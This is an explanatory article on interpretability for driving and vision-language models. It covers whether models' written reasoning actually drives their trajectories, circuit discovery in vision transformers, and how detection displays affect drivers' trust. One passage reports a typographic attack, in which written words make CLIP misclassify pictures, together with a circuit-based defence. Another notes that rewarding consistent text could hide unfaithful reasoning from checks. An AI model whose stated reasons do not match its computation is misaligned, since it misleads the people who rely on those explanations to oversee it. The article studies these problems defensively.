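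The title overstates the result a little. Attention to the right region does not prove that the model extracted the right content from it, and highlighting may help because it removes clutter. Still, a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model missed the relevant part of the picture. For example, a driving model's activations may represent a cyclist that its text leaves out.

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to play games by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. In FrozenLake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into holes, the model's success rate rose from 16% to 78%. The model also got better at answering questions about the pictures, such as how many holes there are, by up to about 11 percentage points across the games.

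To find where the improvement occurred, the researchers trained small classifiers to answer the same questions from the model's activations. In FrozenLake, the classifiers' accuracy on the image encoder's output stayed between 66% and 69% throughout training, while their accuracy on a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. In a card game, the cards' values were almost perfectly readable from the encoder before training began, yet the model won only 1.6% of its games, partly because the game also required arithmetic.

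Attention to the image rose only slightly with training, from 34% to 36% of the average token's attention per image token. But when the researchers increased attention to the image in the untrained model, they reproduced part of the improvement, so attention probably contributed. The encoder extracted no more than before, but the language model represented the scene better, so whether the model learned to "perceive" depends on whether one counts the language model's representation as part of perception.

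### Three ways for words to accompany an action

A driving model outputs a trajectory as well as text, and the text can relate to the trajectory in three ways.

A machine's decision can be explained in words after it has been made. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a program by Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl that gives reasons for the moves of a network playing the video game Frogger. They recorded people thinking aloud as they played, then adapted a translation network to turn moves into similar remarks, such as "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck". Each remark is the kind of thing a person would say after making that move, but it cannot have influenced the game-playing network, which had already chosen the move.

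A model can also produce text alongside an action, using the same internal vectors for both. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that the driving model OmniDrive computes its trajectory in a planning module that does not use the generated text. If such a model correctly describes a cyclist, this suggests that information about the cyclist was available to the planner, but not that the planner used it.

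Finally, the model can use the text to compute the action. It first generates the text *c* from its inputs *x*, which include the camera images and the car's recent movement, and then the trajectory *a* from both:

*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*)

*a* ~ *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*)

The sign ~ means that the model draws its output from the probabilities on the right. The second line includes the images *x* as well as the text, so the model can compute the trajectory from the images and ignore the text. In a concept bottleneck, by contrast, the output depends only on the concept scores.

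NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a prominent model of this third kind. The model generates one sentence, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck", and a separate decoder uses the vectors for the images, the car's movement and the sentence to produce a path about six seconds long. Human annotators and GPT-5 wrote the training sentences. Both looked for causes in the two seconds of video before a decision and used the next six seconds to identify what the driver did. The model therefore learned to imitate outsiders' explanations of human driving.

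NVIDIA reports that the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version without reasoning, and that reinforcement learning made its actions 37% more consistent with its sentences. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance, but functional reasoning need not be faithful. The 12% gain shows only that the reasoning is functional. Learning to write about causes could improve the model's vectors, and thus its driving, even if no individual sentence affects the path it plans.

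### Editing the words and watching the path

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning that four driving models write affects the paths they compute. They edited each model's reasoning and had the model compute the path again from the same images. They either deleted the text, had a language model rewrite the decision (for example, from nudging left to nudging right), or inserted a decision from a different scene. Since a model may react to any change of wording, they also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase.

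The table gives the average distance in metres between the original and new paths, after this subtraction. The column for blanked cameras shows how far the path moved when the models received no images. The last column compares the unedited text with the original path for cases where the text named a direction.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked | Path on the stated side |
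|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.37 | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path went to the side named in the text 93% of the time, so a passenger who read the text would usually predict the turn correctly. Yet replacing the decision in the text with one from another scene hardly changed the path. Deleting the text changed the path more, but so did replacing it with a string of dots. This suggests that AutoVLA depends more on having some normal text in that position than on the content. The text and the path probably agree because both follow from the same inputs, which include a driving instruction.

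Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Rewriting the decision moved its path by 0.64 metres on average and 2.09 metres at the end, so the content of the text can influence the path. But deleting the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it, which suggests that the model can find much the same path without the text. When the model's own text specified a side, the path ended on that side about half the time, which is roughly what chance would produce.

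That last result may look worse than it is. The researchers checked only which side the path ended on, but many of Alpamayo's sentences describe nudges around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its lane. On a curving road, the bend can also easily outweigh a nudge of half a metre. AutoVLA's stated lefts and rights were mostly easier to distinguish, with typical endpoints seven metres apart. A fairer test would measure each path against the centre of the lane.

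Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between words and driving is weak, because even the strongest edit had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and two metres is more than half the width of a typical lane. A model is also sometimes right to resist edited text. If the text says the crosswalk is clear and the images show a pedestrian, the car should stop. A model that behaves this way is safer, but its text does not determine its braking.

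The researchers also erased the object that the text had given as the reason from the images, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran three of the models again. In hundreds of such cases, the new text never treated the erased object as still present. But the path did not always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, while the path stayed about the same. So the text is fairly good evidence of which objects the model has detected, but much weaker evidence of why the car moves as it does.

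### Other tests of driving models

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) reached a stronger conclusion in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. They trained driving models on about 50,000 scenes and varied the information each model received. A model given images, written reasoning and a text list of the car's speed, past positions and destination scored 92.56 out of 100 for its planned path over three seconds. A model given only the list scored 92.92, while one given images and reasoning without the list scored 54.56. Inserting a contradictory decision into the first model's reasoning barely changed its score (92.39).

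They then mirrored the car's recorded sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned path switched sides, but the reasoning still supported the original direction. In one model, this happened in every case they inspected.

These results show that a model can write sensible reasons without using them, but not that all driving models do this. A car's position three seconds ahead depends mostly on how it is already moving, so the models had little need for the images or the text in this task.

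*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell which objects matter. At a green light, for example, the light is a reason the car drives on, a pedestrian on the pavement could become a reason to stop, and a parked car at the roadside is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% of 7,285 questions correctly. Four did worse than the 45.8% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers counted unparseable answers as wrong. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how well the models predicted the car's real path, with a correlation of −0.1 across models.

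With only 13 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. The comparison is also between models, so it cannot show whether a model's words affect its own driving. Chembu and colleagues tested this in a single scene, where contradictory reasoning left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged. Manalu and colleagues found an effect on the same model in a much larger test, so there is good reason not to generalise from the one scene.

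### Do robots use the words they receive?

Researchers can also test the connection between language and action by changing a robot's instructions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) did this with two models that control robot arms, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded household tasks and altered the instructions by replacing words with synonyms, reversing directions, naming objects that were not there or deleting the instruction entirely. To find where a change took effect, they copied activations from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one, layer by layer, and measured how the predicted movement changed. Because this is slow, they used gradients to estimate most of the effects.

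In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the correct one, while swapping "left" and "right" had a far larger effect. This is probably because the recordings cover only ten tasks, so the scene is usually enough to identify the object the robot should pick up. If there are two plates on the table, though, the instruction is needed to identify which one the robot should use.

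The estimates for π0.5 are less reliable because their correlation with the exact measurements was only 0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T N1.7. The study also measured only whether the instruction influenced the movement, not whether the robot followed it correctly. A robot that reaches for the usual mug when asked for a banana has not understood the request, and it would be unwise to rely on its explanation for that choice.

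### Training for agreement

One remedy for training that does not reward faithful text is to change the reward. Foutter and colleagues first compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The planned path often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a critic, a second model that checks whether the scene description fits the image, the justification fits the description, and the decision and path fit the justification. With the critic's assessment as an additional reward, faithfulness by their measure was 4% higher than with the best existing alignment method. The model also responded 1.6 times as strongly as an existing model to rare, artificially altered scenes.

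The second result is more convincing because it concerns how the model reacts to a changed scene. Foutter and colleagues themselves prove that agreement alone can mislead. A faithful model must produce consistent text, but a model can also produce consistent text while computing its path in a way the text doesn't describe. Rewarding consistency could make such a model harder to detect by removing the contradictions that now reveal it.

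### Why fluent text invites belief

A verbal explanation can be useful even when it doesn't describe how the machine works. Riedl told MIT Technology Review that when he watched the Go program AlphaGo play the champion Lee Sedol, the commentators talked about what the program was thinking. He said that was not how AlphaGo worked, but he felt he needed their account to follow the game. Similarly, a passenger may be content to learn that the car is waiting for a cyclist, while an engineer looking for the cause of a fault needs more than that.

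A verbal explanation doesn't show how the model produced it. A blurred heatmap at least looks imprecise, but a grammatical sentence with "because" in it looks like a finished explanation, whether or not the model used that reasoning. In *CausalDriveBench*, the driving model ORION answered 57% of the questions correctly, but its reasoning scored only 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 2. Checking the answers alone would not have revealed how weak the reasoning was.

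A study of charts provides direct evidence that people overtrust explanations. Researchers at Microsoft gave 11 of the company's AI professionals two popular tools that plot what a model relies on. Many misread the plots and became too confident in the model, even when the researchers had altered the plots so that they made no sense. Some made up stories to explain the oddities. A survey of about 200 other professionals found similar confusion. The study did not test explanations in words, but a sentence like "yielding to the cyclist" would give readers a ready-made story, so they would not have to invent one.

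## How does explaining perception differ from explaining a language model?

A driving model that writes sentences contains a language model, and researchers have studied the internal computations of language models much more than those of vision networks. Both are usually transformers, so many tools for studying one should also work on the other. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024, in collaboration with Neel Nanda) introduced software for applying these tools to images. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a network computes its outputs from its weights and activations. Most of the tools do work on vision networks, but researchers have had to adapt them because images lack several features that make text easier to study.

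### What text has and images lack

A language model's tokens come from a fixed list of perhaps 50,000, so an engineer can check the whole list to find which tokens activate a unit in the first layer. She cannot do this with images, because the 768 numbers in a patch have 256 possible values each, which allows about 10¹⁸⁵⁰ different patches. Replacing one token in a sentence, such as "cyclist" with "driver", usually changes the meaning, whereas the smallest change to a photograph makes one pixel imperceptibly redder. An advantage of continuous values is that gradient ascent works on pixels, while it cannot move a token gradually from one word to another.

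A language model also uses the token list at its output, where its last matrix converts the final vector into one score per token. The vectors at both ends of the network therefore correspond to words. A vision transformer has no such list at the input, and at the output it has only the labels its designers chose, if any. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The network's design does not determine which description is right.

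Meaning is also more spread out in images. The word "van" takes up one token, but the van in the street photograph might cover 40 of the 196 patches, and most of those 40 show only plain metal. A token in a language model can normally draw only on earlier tokens, so in "The cyclist passed the van", the vector for "cyclist" contains nothing about the van. In the photograph, information can pass both ways between the cyclist's patches and the van's.

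This makes it harder to trace where information came from, and some discoveries about language models have no clear meaning for images. An induction head, for example, is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. Patches have no such order, and Joseph leaves open whether vision transformers contain anything similar. There are also far more connections to trace. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* points out that studies of language models mostly use short texts, while an image has hundreds of tokens. Attention can link only 55 pairs in a ten-token sentence, counting each token's link to itself, compared with roughly 38,000 pairs of patches in the photograph.

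Many visual features have no familiar name either. In the same paper, the researchers and 16 non-specialists judged whether features from sparse autoencoders were interpretable. Both groups rated the features as more interpretable than single units in every layer, but rated features in the middle layers lower than those at the beginning and end. Some middle-layer features respond to the narrow space between two objects, or to vanishing points. A driver passing the cyclist pays attention to the space between the bicycle and the van, but might not think of it as something a network could detect.

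People can check pictures much faster than text. A person can see in a second or two that nine photographs all contain wheels, but needs minutes to read nine passages of text, and what the passages have in common may be a point of grammar. But as with heatmaps, a picture can look right at a glance without being faithful to the model.

### Guessing the answer early

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced for GPT language models in 2020, depends directly on the token list. Since each layer only adds to a running vector of fixed length, called the residual stream, an engineer can stop at any layer and apply the output matrix there:

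scores = *W*_out · norm(*hₗ*)

Here *hₗ* is the vector after layer *l*, and norm is the network's final normalisation step. Given the text "The car stopped behind the", the highest-scoring token might be "road" halfway through the network and "van" near the end. The engineer gets a guess in words from every layer without training anything.

Joseph applied this to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. She put every patch's vector into the output layer, not just the class token's, and displayed each patch's top label as an emoji. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the patches on the cat were labelled "cat" and those on the toilet "toilet", so the emojis formed a rough map of the objects. This result was not guaranteed, because training had rewarded only the class token's answer. The labels also changed between layers. The cat was still labelled "dog" at the input to block 9,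 but "cat" at the input to block 10.

The lens can only choose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. About 120 are breeds of dog, but none is "child" or "cyclist". The lens labelled some children playing with a lion "abaya", a long robe. Joseph suspects that the children's ethnicity influenced the label, and he attributes such biased guesses to the small vocabulary. In the street photograph, the best available labels for the cyclist would be "mountain bike" and "crash helmet", which would not show whether the network represents the rider.

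The lens also works badly in early layers. Joseph explains that different layers may encode the same thing in different directions. Suppose an early layer encodes "cat" along (0, 1), while the output layer measures it along (1, 0). A vector of (0, 5) then represents a cat strongly, but the lens gives it a score of zero. She suggests checking the results with a tuned lens, which learns a separate conversion for each layer. This would fix the problem in this example, but a learned conversion can also extract information that later layers ignore, as a concept classifier can.

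### Swapping a word or repainting a street

Activation patching tests whether a component of a network affects the answer. An engineer copies the component's activation from one run of the network into another, as Wulff and Cangelosi did with altered robot instructions. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". The engineer runs the Italy sentence but replaces one attention head's output with the output it gave for the France sentence. If the answer changes to "Paris", the head carries information about the country. The test is precise because the sentences differ in only one token and the other tokens stay in the same positions.

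An image has no single token to swap. Covering the cyclist with a grey square has the same drawback as in masking methods, because the network may respond to the square itself. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman attributes the shortage of such research on models that combine images and text to the lack of effective ways to corrupt images. A more natural method is to segment the cyclist, or find the exact outline, and then use inpainting, in which an image generator fills the gap with plausible background. The result shows the same street without the cyclist, but dozens of patches have changed, and their new content depends on the generator.

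Joseph changed a vision transformer's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie" by patching the output of one attention head at the class token. That head collects information from the image patches showing the cat's face and ears. This was a demonstration, and she lists as an open problem whether the head plays the same role in other pictures.

### From curve detectors to transformer circuits

Patching one component at a time shows which components matter, but not how they work together. To learn that, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network's connections that suffices for a particular behaviour. The idea came from vision. Olah and colleagues followed the weights of curve detectors in InceptionV1 back to simpler detectors for lines and curves at similar angles. This works in a CNN because the weights between two filters are fixed and apply everywhere in the picture.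 In a transformer, attention determines which image patches exchange information, and this changes with each image, so researchers cannot trace the route from the weights alone.

Curve detectors exist in transformers too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found features in the second layer of a vision transformer that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover all angles. Other features respond to particular rows, columns or patches, much as some units in language models respond to a token's position.

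The paper then linked features across layers into circuits. To keep the circuits small, the researchers averaged each feature over all patches and used gradients to estimate each link's importance. They measured faithfulness as the share of the target label's score that a circuit preserves, with 0% for an empty circuit and 100% for the full model. On average across circuit sizes, feature circuits preserved 94% for the supervised transformer, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP. Circuits built from individual units instead of features preserved only 61%, 43% and 32%. But averaging over patches discards location, so the circuits cannot show whether a wheel feature was active on the cyclist's bicycle or on a parked one.

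### Vi-CD, step by step

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) introduces Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), which adapts a method that removes connections from a language model one by one.

It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, and the network's input and output. Every component adds its result to the residual stream, so each one receives the sum of all earlier contributions. Each term in this sum is an edge that can be removed separately. To limit the number of edges, all heads in a layer share one receiving node but send their results separately. With 12 layers of 12 heads, this leaves about 2,000 edges instead of about 11,600.

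For each class, Żukowska and colleagues took 128 photographs that the network classified correctly. They paired each with a version in which inpainting had replaced the object. The input to a node *v* is then

in(*v*) = Σ*ᵤ* [*iᵤᵥ* *rᵤ*(*x*) + (1 − *iᵤᵥ*) *rᵤ*(*x̃*)]

where *x* is the original photograph, *x̃* is the version without the object, and *rᵤ* is the contribution of an earlier node *u*. The indicator *iᵤᵥ* is 1 if the edge from *u* to *v* belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Edges in the circuit therefore carry what the network computes with the object present, and all others carry what it computes without the object.

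Suppose a node receives contributions from two heads and an MLP. To keep the example short, each contribution is a single number instead of a vector.

| Edge from | Zebra present | Zebra painted over | Node's input if only this edge is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |
| Head B | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 |
| MLP | 4 | 0 | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 |

With all three edges in the circuit, the node's input is 9. Removing the edge from head B leaves it at 9, so the node doesn't depend on that edge for information about the zebra.

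Vi-CD starts with the complete graph and tries removing each edge *e* in turn. It removes the edge for good if the score *s* for the target label barely falls:

*s*(*C*) − *s*(*C* without *e*) < *δ*

Here *C* is the circuit at that stage. The next test uses the smaller circuit, so the order of the tests can affect the result. Żukowska and colleagues chose the threshold *δ* for each class so that the circuit kept over 80% of the network's performance. They then measured faithfulness differently, as the share of images that the circuit alone classified correctly.

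On the ImageNet transformer, Vi-CD found almost perfectly accurate circuits with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total. It also found small, accurate circuits in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The best competing method estimates the effect of every edge from averaged gradients, much like integrated gradients, and its circuits needed about ten times as many edges for the same accuracy. On the ImageNet transformer, a simpler gradient method was hardly better than removing edges at random. Vi-CD is slower than both gradient methods because it has to test every edge at least once.

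### How much a circuit explains

These accuracy figures cover only images of the target class. A subnetwork that classified every image as a zebra would also score 100%, so the figures do not show that the circuit can recognize that a horse is not a zebra. Żukowska and colleagues provide some evidence that it can, since combining the circuits of two classes produced a classifier that could tell the two classes apart.

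The inpainting also leaves the background in place, and edges outside the circuit still carry information about the background. Żukowska and colleagues intended this because they wanted circuits for objects, but it makes the method unsuitable for finding many of the shortcuts that engineers worry about. If the horse classifier with the source tag had been a transformer, the tag would have appeared in both versions of each photograph, so Vi-CD could have produced a small, accurate circuit for "horse" without showing that the answer depended on the tag.

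Circuits for the same class also vary with the sample of photographs. Their overlap, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit, was between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.6, two circuits of 200 edges share 150 and differ in 50 each. Żukowska and colleagues think the network contains several routes that can do the same job. An edge's absence from one circuit therefore doesn't show that it is irrelevant. Overlap between circuits for different classes reflects meaning to some extent, since the circuit for "revolver" had more in common with those for rifles than with those for animals.

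The best evidence that the circuits matter comes from interfering with them. Żukowska and colleagues looked for circuits behind OpenCLIP's tendency to classify a picture by words written on it. They used the picture with writing as *x* and the plain one as *x̃*, then computed the average direction in which the writing changed each component's output. When the network ran on new pictures, they subtracted this direction:

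*h*′ = *h* − *α* max(0, *c*) *v*

Here *h* is the component's output for a patch, *v* is the direction of change, *c* measures how much of *v* the output contains, and *α* sets the strength.

| Writing | Attack succeeds | Correct on attacked pictures | Correct on plain pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
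| Words around the edge | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose *α* to cut successful attacks by 90%, so the first column is less impressive than it looks. The loss of accuracy on plain pictures is more informative. It was small for the defence against writing inside the picture, but about seven percentage points for the defence against writing around the border. Circuits of the same size made from other edges did not have the same effect, so the defence depends on the particular route.

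### Circuits with words attached

A list of 200 edges between attention heads shows which heads are connected but not what information passes between them. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) built circuits from nodes they could label. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, so the transcoders' features describe a step in the computation.

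Ding and colleagues collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts, such as "angry", to study how CLIP and DINO recognise concepts that no picture can show directly. In the circuits they traced, colours and simple shapes came first, then objects such as fire or a face, and finally the abstract concept. The models processed icons with readable writing by a different route. Interfering with the features for concrete things affected the abstract answer, so those features contributed to it rather than merely being active at the same time.

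The labels may make these circuits look simpler than they are. An AI model listed what was visible in each icon, and a feature could receive only labels from that list. For instance, a feature that responds to both red things and circles would be labeled "red" whenever the icon contained something red but no circle. Every label therefore fits its icon, even if the feature has several meanings.

### Visual features inside a language model

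In a vision-language model, the image vectors enter a network that has a vocabulary. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) investigated at what point in the network these vectors start to resemble the vectors for text. They connected CLIP's image encoder to a small language model, Gemma 2, and trained only the matrix between them. Because the language model did not change, they could analyse it with sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained for it on text.

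In the early layers, the autoencoders reconstructed the image vectors poorly and needed many features. Both measures improved with depth and levelled off around layer 18 of 26. The researchers also took the three strongest features for each of 1,000 images, leaving out very common ones, and asked GPT-4o whether any feature's description matched something in the picture. Matches became much more frequent at about the same depth. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the image vectors are fully mapped onto language features by then, but autoencoders trained on text cannot identify purely visual information that they have no features for. Their model was also weaker than ordinary ones, answering 40% of the questions in one standard test correctly, compared with 62% for a model whose language part had also been trained on images.

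*LatentLens* (2026) found readable image vectors in much earlier layers. It compares an image patch's vector with the vectors the language model computes for words in short phrases, and displays the phrases that match best. In one randomly chosen example from layer 0, the matches included "the cat's tail is frizzy", while the logit lens returned "cir", "faucet" and "rawn". Early layers therefore seem unreadable partly because of the logit lens. But the best match can still be poor. If a vector's similarity is 0.2 to the right phrase and 0.1 to all others, *LatentLens* displays the right phrase, even though language features may be unable to reconstruct the vector. The two studies also used different models, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

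It helps that language models have features for visual things before they are connected to a camera. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic research in which the same feature was active for eyes in a face made of typed characters, in the code for a drawing and in prose. However, the language model can only use what the image encoder passes on. Rudman reports that the encoders in such models often give geometrically different shapes similar vectors, and that the models did extremely badly at counting the sides of abstract shapes.

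### Words inside a robot's controller

Robot policies built on language models inherit the vocabulary, even if they output only movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this to interpret π0 and OpenVLA, two models that control robot arms. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP(*x*) = Σ*ᵢ* *fᵢ*(*x*) *wᵢ*

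The input *x* determines the activations *fᵢ*, but each vector *wᵢ* is the same for every input. Häon and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to these vectors, as in the logit lens, and listed the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each. They counted a vector as interpretable if at least four of its tokens had something in common. About as many vectors passed this test in π0 as in the vision-language model it came from, although training on robot data had taught π0 to output only codes for movements.

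To test whether the words mattered, they picked groups of vectors whose tokens suggested "fast" or "slow" and set their activations to a fixed high value. In simulated household tasks, OpenVLA's gripper moved 28% further on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" one. The effect varied widely between settings and was close to zero in the weakest. Both groups involved an intervention, so the comparison does not show how either differs from the robot's normal movement. Still, it is evidence that some internal directions with readable names influence what the arm does. A driving network trained only on camera images and trajectories has no vocabulary to supply such names.

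### Does vision need separate research?

In the post, Joseph called work on images and other non-language data crucial for AI safety, which started a debate in the comments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought such work was a reasonable way to diversify research, but found "crucial" odd when mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. He compared it to saying that research on building fusion power plants must not be limited to the United States, when nobody has shown that fusion power works. He also doubted that a method could solve the important problems for language and then fail for images. He later suggested that a useful method should do something specific better than existing methods, at least in a test setting.

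The commenter nostalgebraist, who invented the logit lens, argued that some general insights may be easier to find in images. Image generators are much smaller than language models of comparable ability, and for some image models the right output is known exactly. An image autoencoder, for example, should return the picture it received, whereas nobody knows the correct probability of each next word in a text. Working with words may also lead researchers to look only for concepts they can already name. nostalgebraist made up the "frobnoloid" as an example of something a model recognises because it is useful, but that people have no word for. Such concepts are much harder to ignore in images.

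Joseph agreed with much of Greenblatt's criticism but suggested that language may be the special case, because people have already divided the world into words before a language model processes it. A machine with unfamiliar sensors could have concepts much harder to name. In a later post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, she again opposed prioritizing language models.

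Research since then supports parts of both arguments. Vi-CD's defence against written words does not clearly meet Greenblatt's standard, because its main comparisons are with an unprotected model and with random circuits. Joseph and colleagues' method of suppressing sparse autoencoder features in CLIP does meet it for this narrow problem, because it worked better than earlier defences. That is still far from making powerful systems safe. Nanda himself has since concluded that the field's most ambitious aim, a deep and reliable understanding of what a model is thinking, is probably out of reach.

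Greenblatt was largely right that the methods would transfer, since the logit lens, patching and circuits all work on images in some form. But the simple gradient method for finding circuits, which came from work on language models, did little better than chance on a vision transformer. Finding this out required testing the method on images, which is a good argument for separate work on vision, even if "crucial" was too strong.

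Researchers have found the unnamed concepts that nostalgebraist expected, for example in the middle layers of vision transformers and in DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features. There is less evidence that studying these concepts has helped anyone understand language models. Early work on curve detectors gave language researchers the idea of circuits, but sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the logit lens have mostly moved from language research to vision. Researchers still tend to label a feature with the nearest words, as Ding and colleagues did. When no words fit, the best they can do is show people several images that activate the feature and let them work out what the images have in common.

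## What should be shown to whom, and when?

What to show someone depends on what they have to decide and how long they have. An engineer can spend an afternoon working out what nine photographs have in common, but a pedestrian at the kerb has a couple of seconds to decide whether a car is going to stop.

| Recipient | Decision | Time | Suitable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Whether to take over | Seconds | Sound or vibration for doubt; detected objects and planned path |
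| Passenger | Whether to relax or call for help | Usually minutes | Detected objects; a short reason for odd behaviour |
| Remote operator | How to help a stuck car | Seconds to minutes | Camera video with detections and planned path on top |
| Pedestrian | Whether to cross | A few seconds | The car's braking; a simple signal of what it will do |
| Clinician | Whether to accept a finding | Seconds to minutes | Marked location; a probability checked on local patients |
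| Engineer | What to fix | Days | Features, circuits and tests that change the input |
| Accident investigator | What caused the event | Months | Timed record of what the software computed |

### What a drawn cyclist tells the driver

A drawing of a cyclist on a dashboard screen shows that the car has detected one, but the planner may not have used that information. In the track test by Kenny and colleagues, the planner received no data on cyclists, so a driver who took such a drawing to mean that the car would stop would have been wrong.

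If a cyclist is missing from the screen, the network may have failed to detect him, or the display software may have left him out because his score was below a threshold. A safety driver would benefit from a screen that also highlights the objects that affect the vehicle's plan. To find them, the computer could remove one detected object at a time and plan again, which takes ten extra planning runs for ten objects.

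Most user studies of such displays measure trust, mental workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is around the car and what will happen next. In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) coloured road users and signs by type, as if on the windscreen. In their first online study, 32 people watched simulated rides in which the colouring was always correct. Situation awareness, measured with a standard questionnaire, was 16.3 without colouring and 19.6 with it. Trust was 4.3 without colouring and 5.2 with it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

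In the second study, 41 people watched footage of a real drive through the German city of Ulm, coloured by a network that made mistakes. Awareness rose from 16.6 to 21.0, while trust and workload barely changed. One participant said the display revealed "how bad the recognition still works" and that without it they had trusted the car too much. Another wanted less flicker, which the researchers had deliberately kept because it shows where the network's classifications are uncertain. Removing it would make the display more pleasant but less faithful to the network's output, and could hide a warning like the unstable classification in Tempe.

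People rated their own awareness, so these scores do not show that anyone noticed more. The network only processed a phone video after the drive and had no part in the driving. The studies therefore test how people react to a display of detections, but cannot test whether the display helps them predict what a real car will do.

Trust also grows with habit. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, showed 50 people two eight-minute drives a day for three days, with a display of imperfect detections and predictions of whether pedestrians would cross. Average trust rose from 3.43 to 3.92 out of 5, although the networks did not improve over the three days. Awareness and workload stayed level. No group watched the drives without the display, so people may simply have got used to the rides.

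People may also judge the car by its display. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues compared displays of detections, predictions and planned manoeuvres in an online study with 216 participants. The displays of predictions did worst, and people who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities.

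Designers can tune displays by asking people how they feel. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used software to adjust 16 display settings, such as the transparency of the planned path, to improve ratings of trust, safety and workload. In a three-day online study with 74 people, continued adjustment improved all the ratings. But maximising trust does not favour displays that reveal errors. To keep such displays, the software would also need to optimise for another measure, such as how well people predict the car's mistakes.

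### When to interrupt

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested displays that laid computer graphics over passengers' view in cars on the road. They compared showing what the car perceived, what it attended to, or both, either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety, usability and awareness without adding to their workload, even though it gave no reasons for the car's actions. The researchers suggest using an estimate of traffic risk to decide when to show explanations, especially if passengers feel overwhelmed.

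Keeping the display blank until the estimated risk rises is sensible for a passenger, but it can leave a safety driver unwarned because the estimate depends on what the car has detected. If the network misses a pedestrian, the estimate does not rise, and the display stays blank when the driver most needs to look up.

Messages could instead depend on what the driver has seen. In *Explainability in Automated Driving*, Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out that a message about a pedestrian is redundant if the driver has already noticed her but vital if he has not, and they propose using his gaze to tell the difference. This would cut unnecessary messages, although people can look straight at something without noticing it. Like the risk estimate, this method can only produce messages about things the car has detected.

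In a driving simulator study reported in *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), 32 people trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand rather than afterwards. Their anxiety and workload did not differ between the two conditions.

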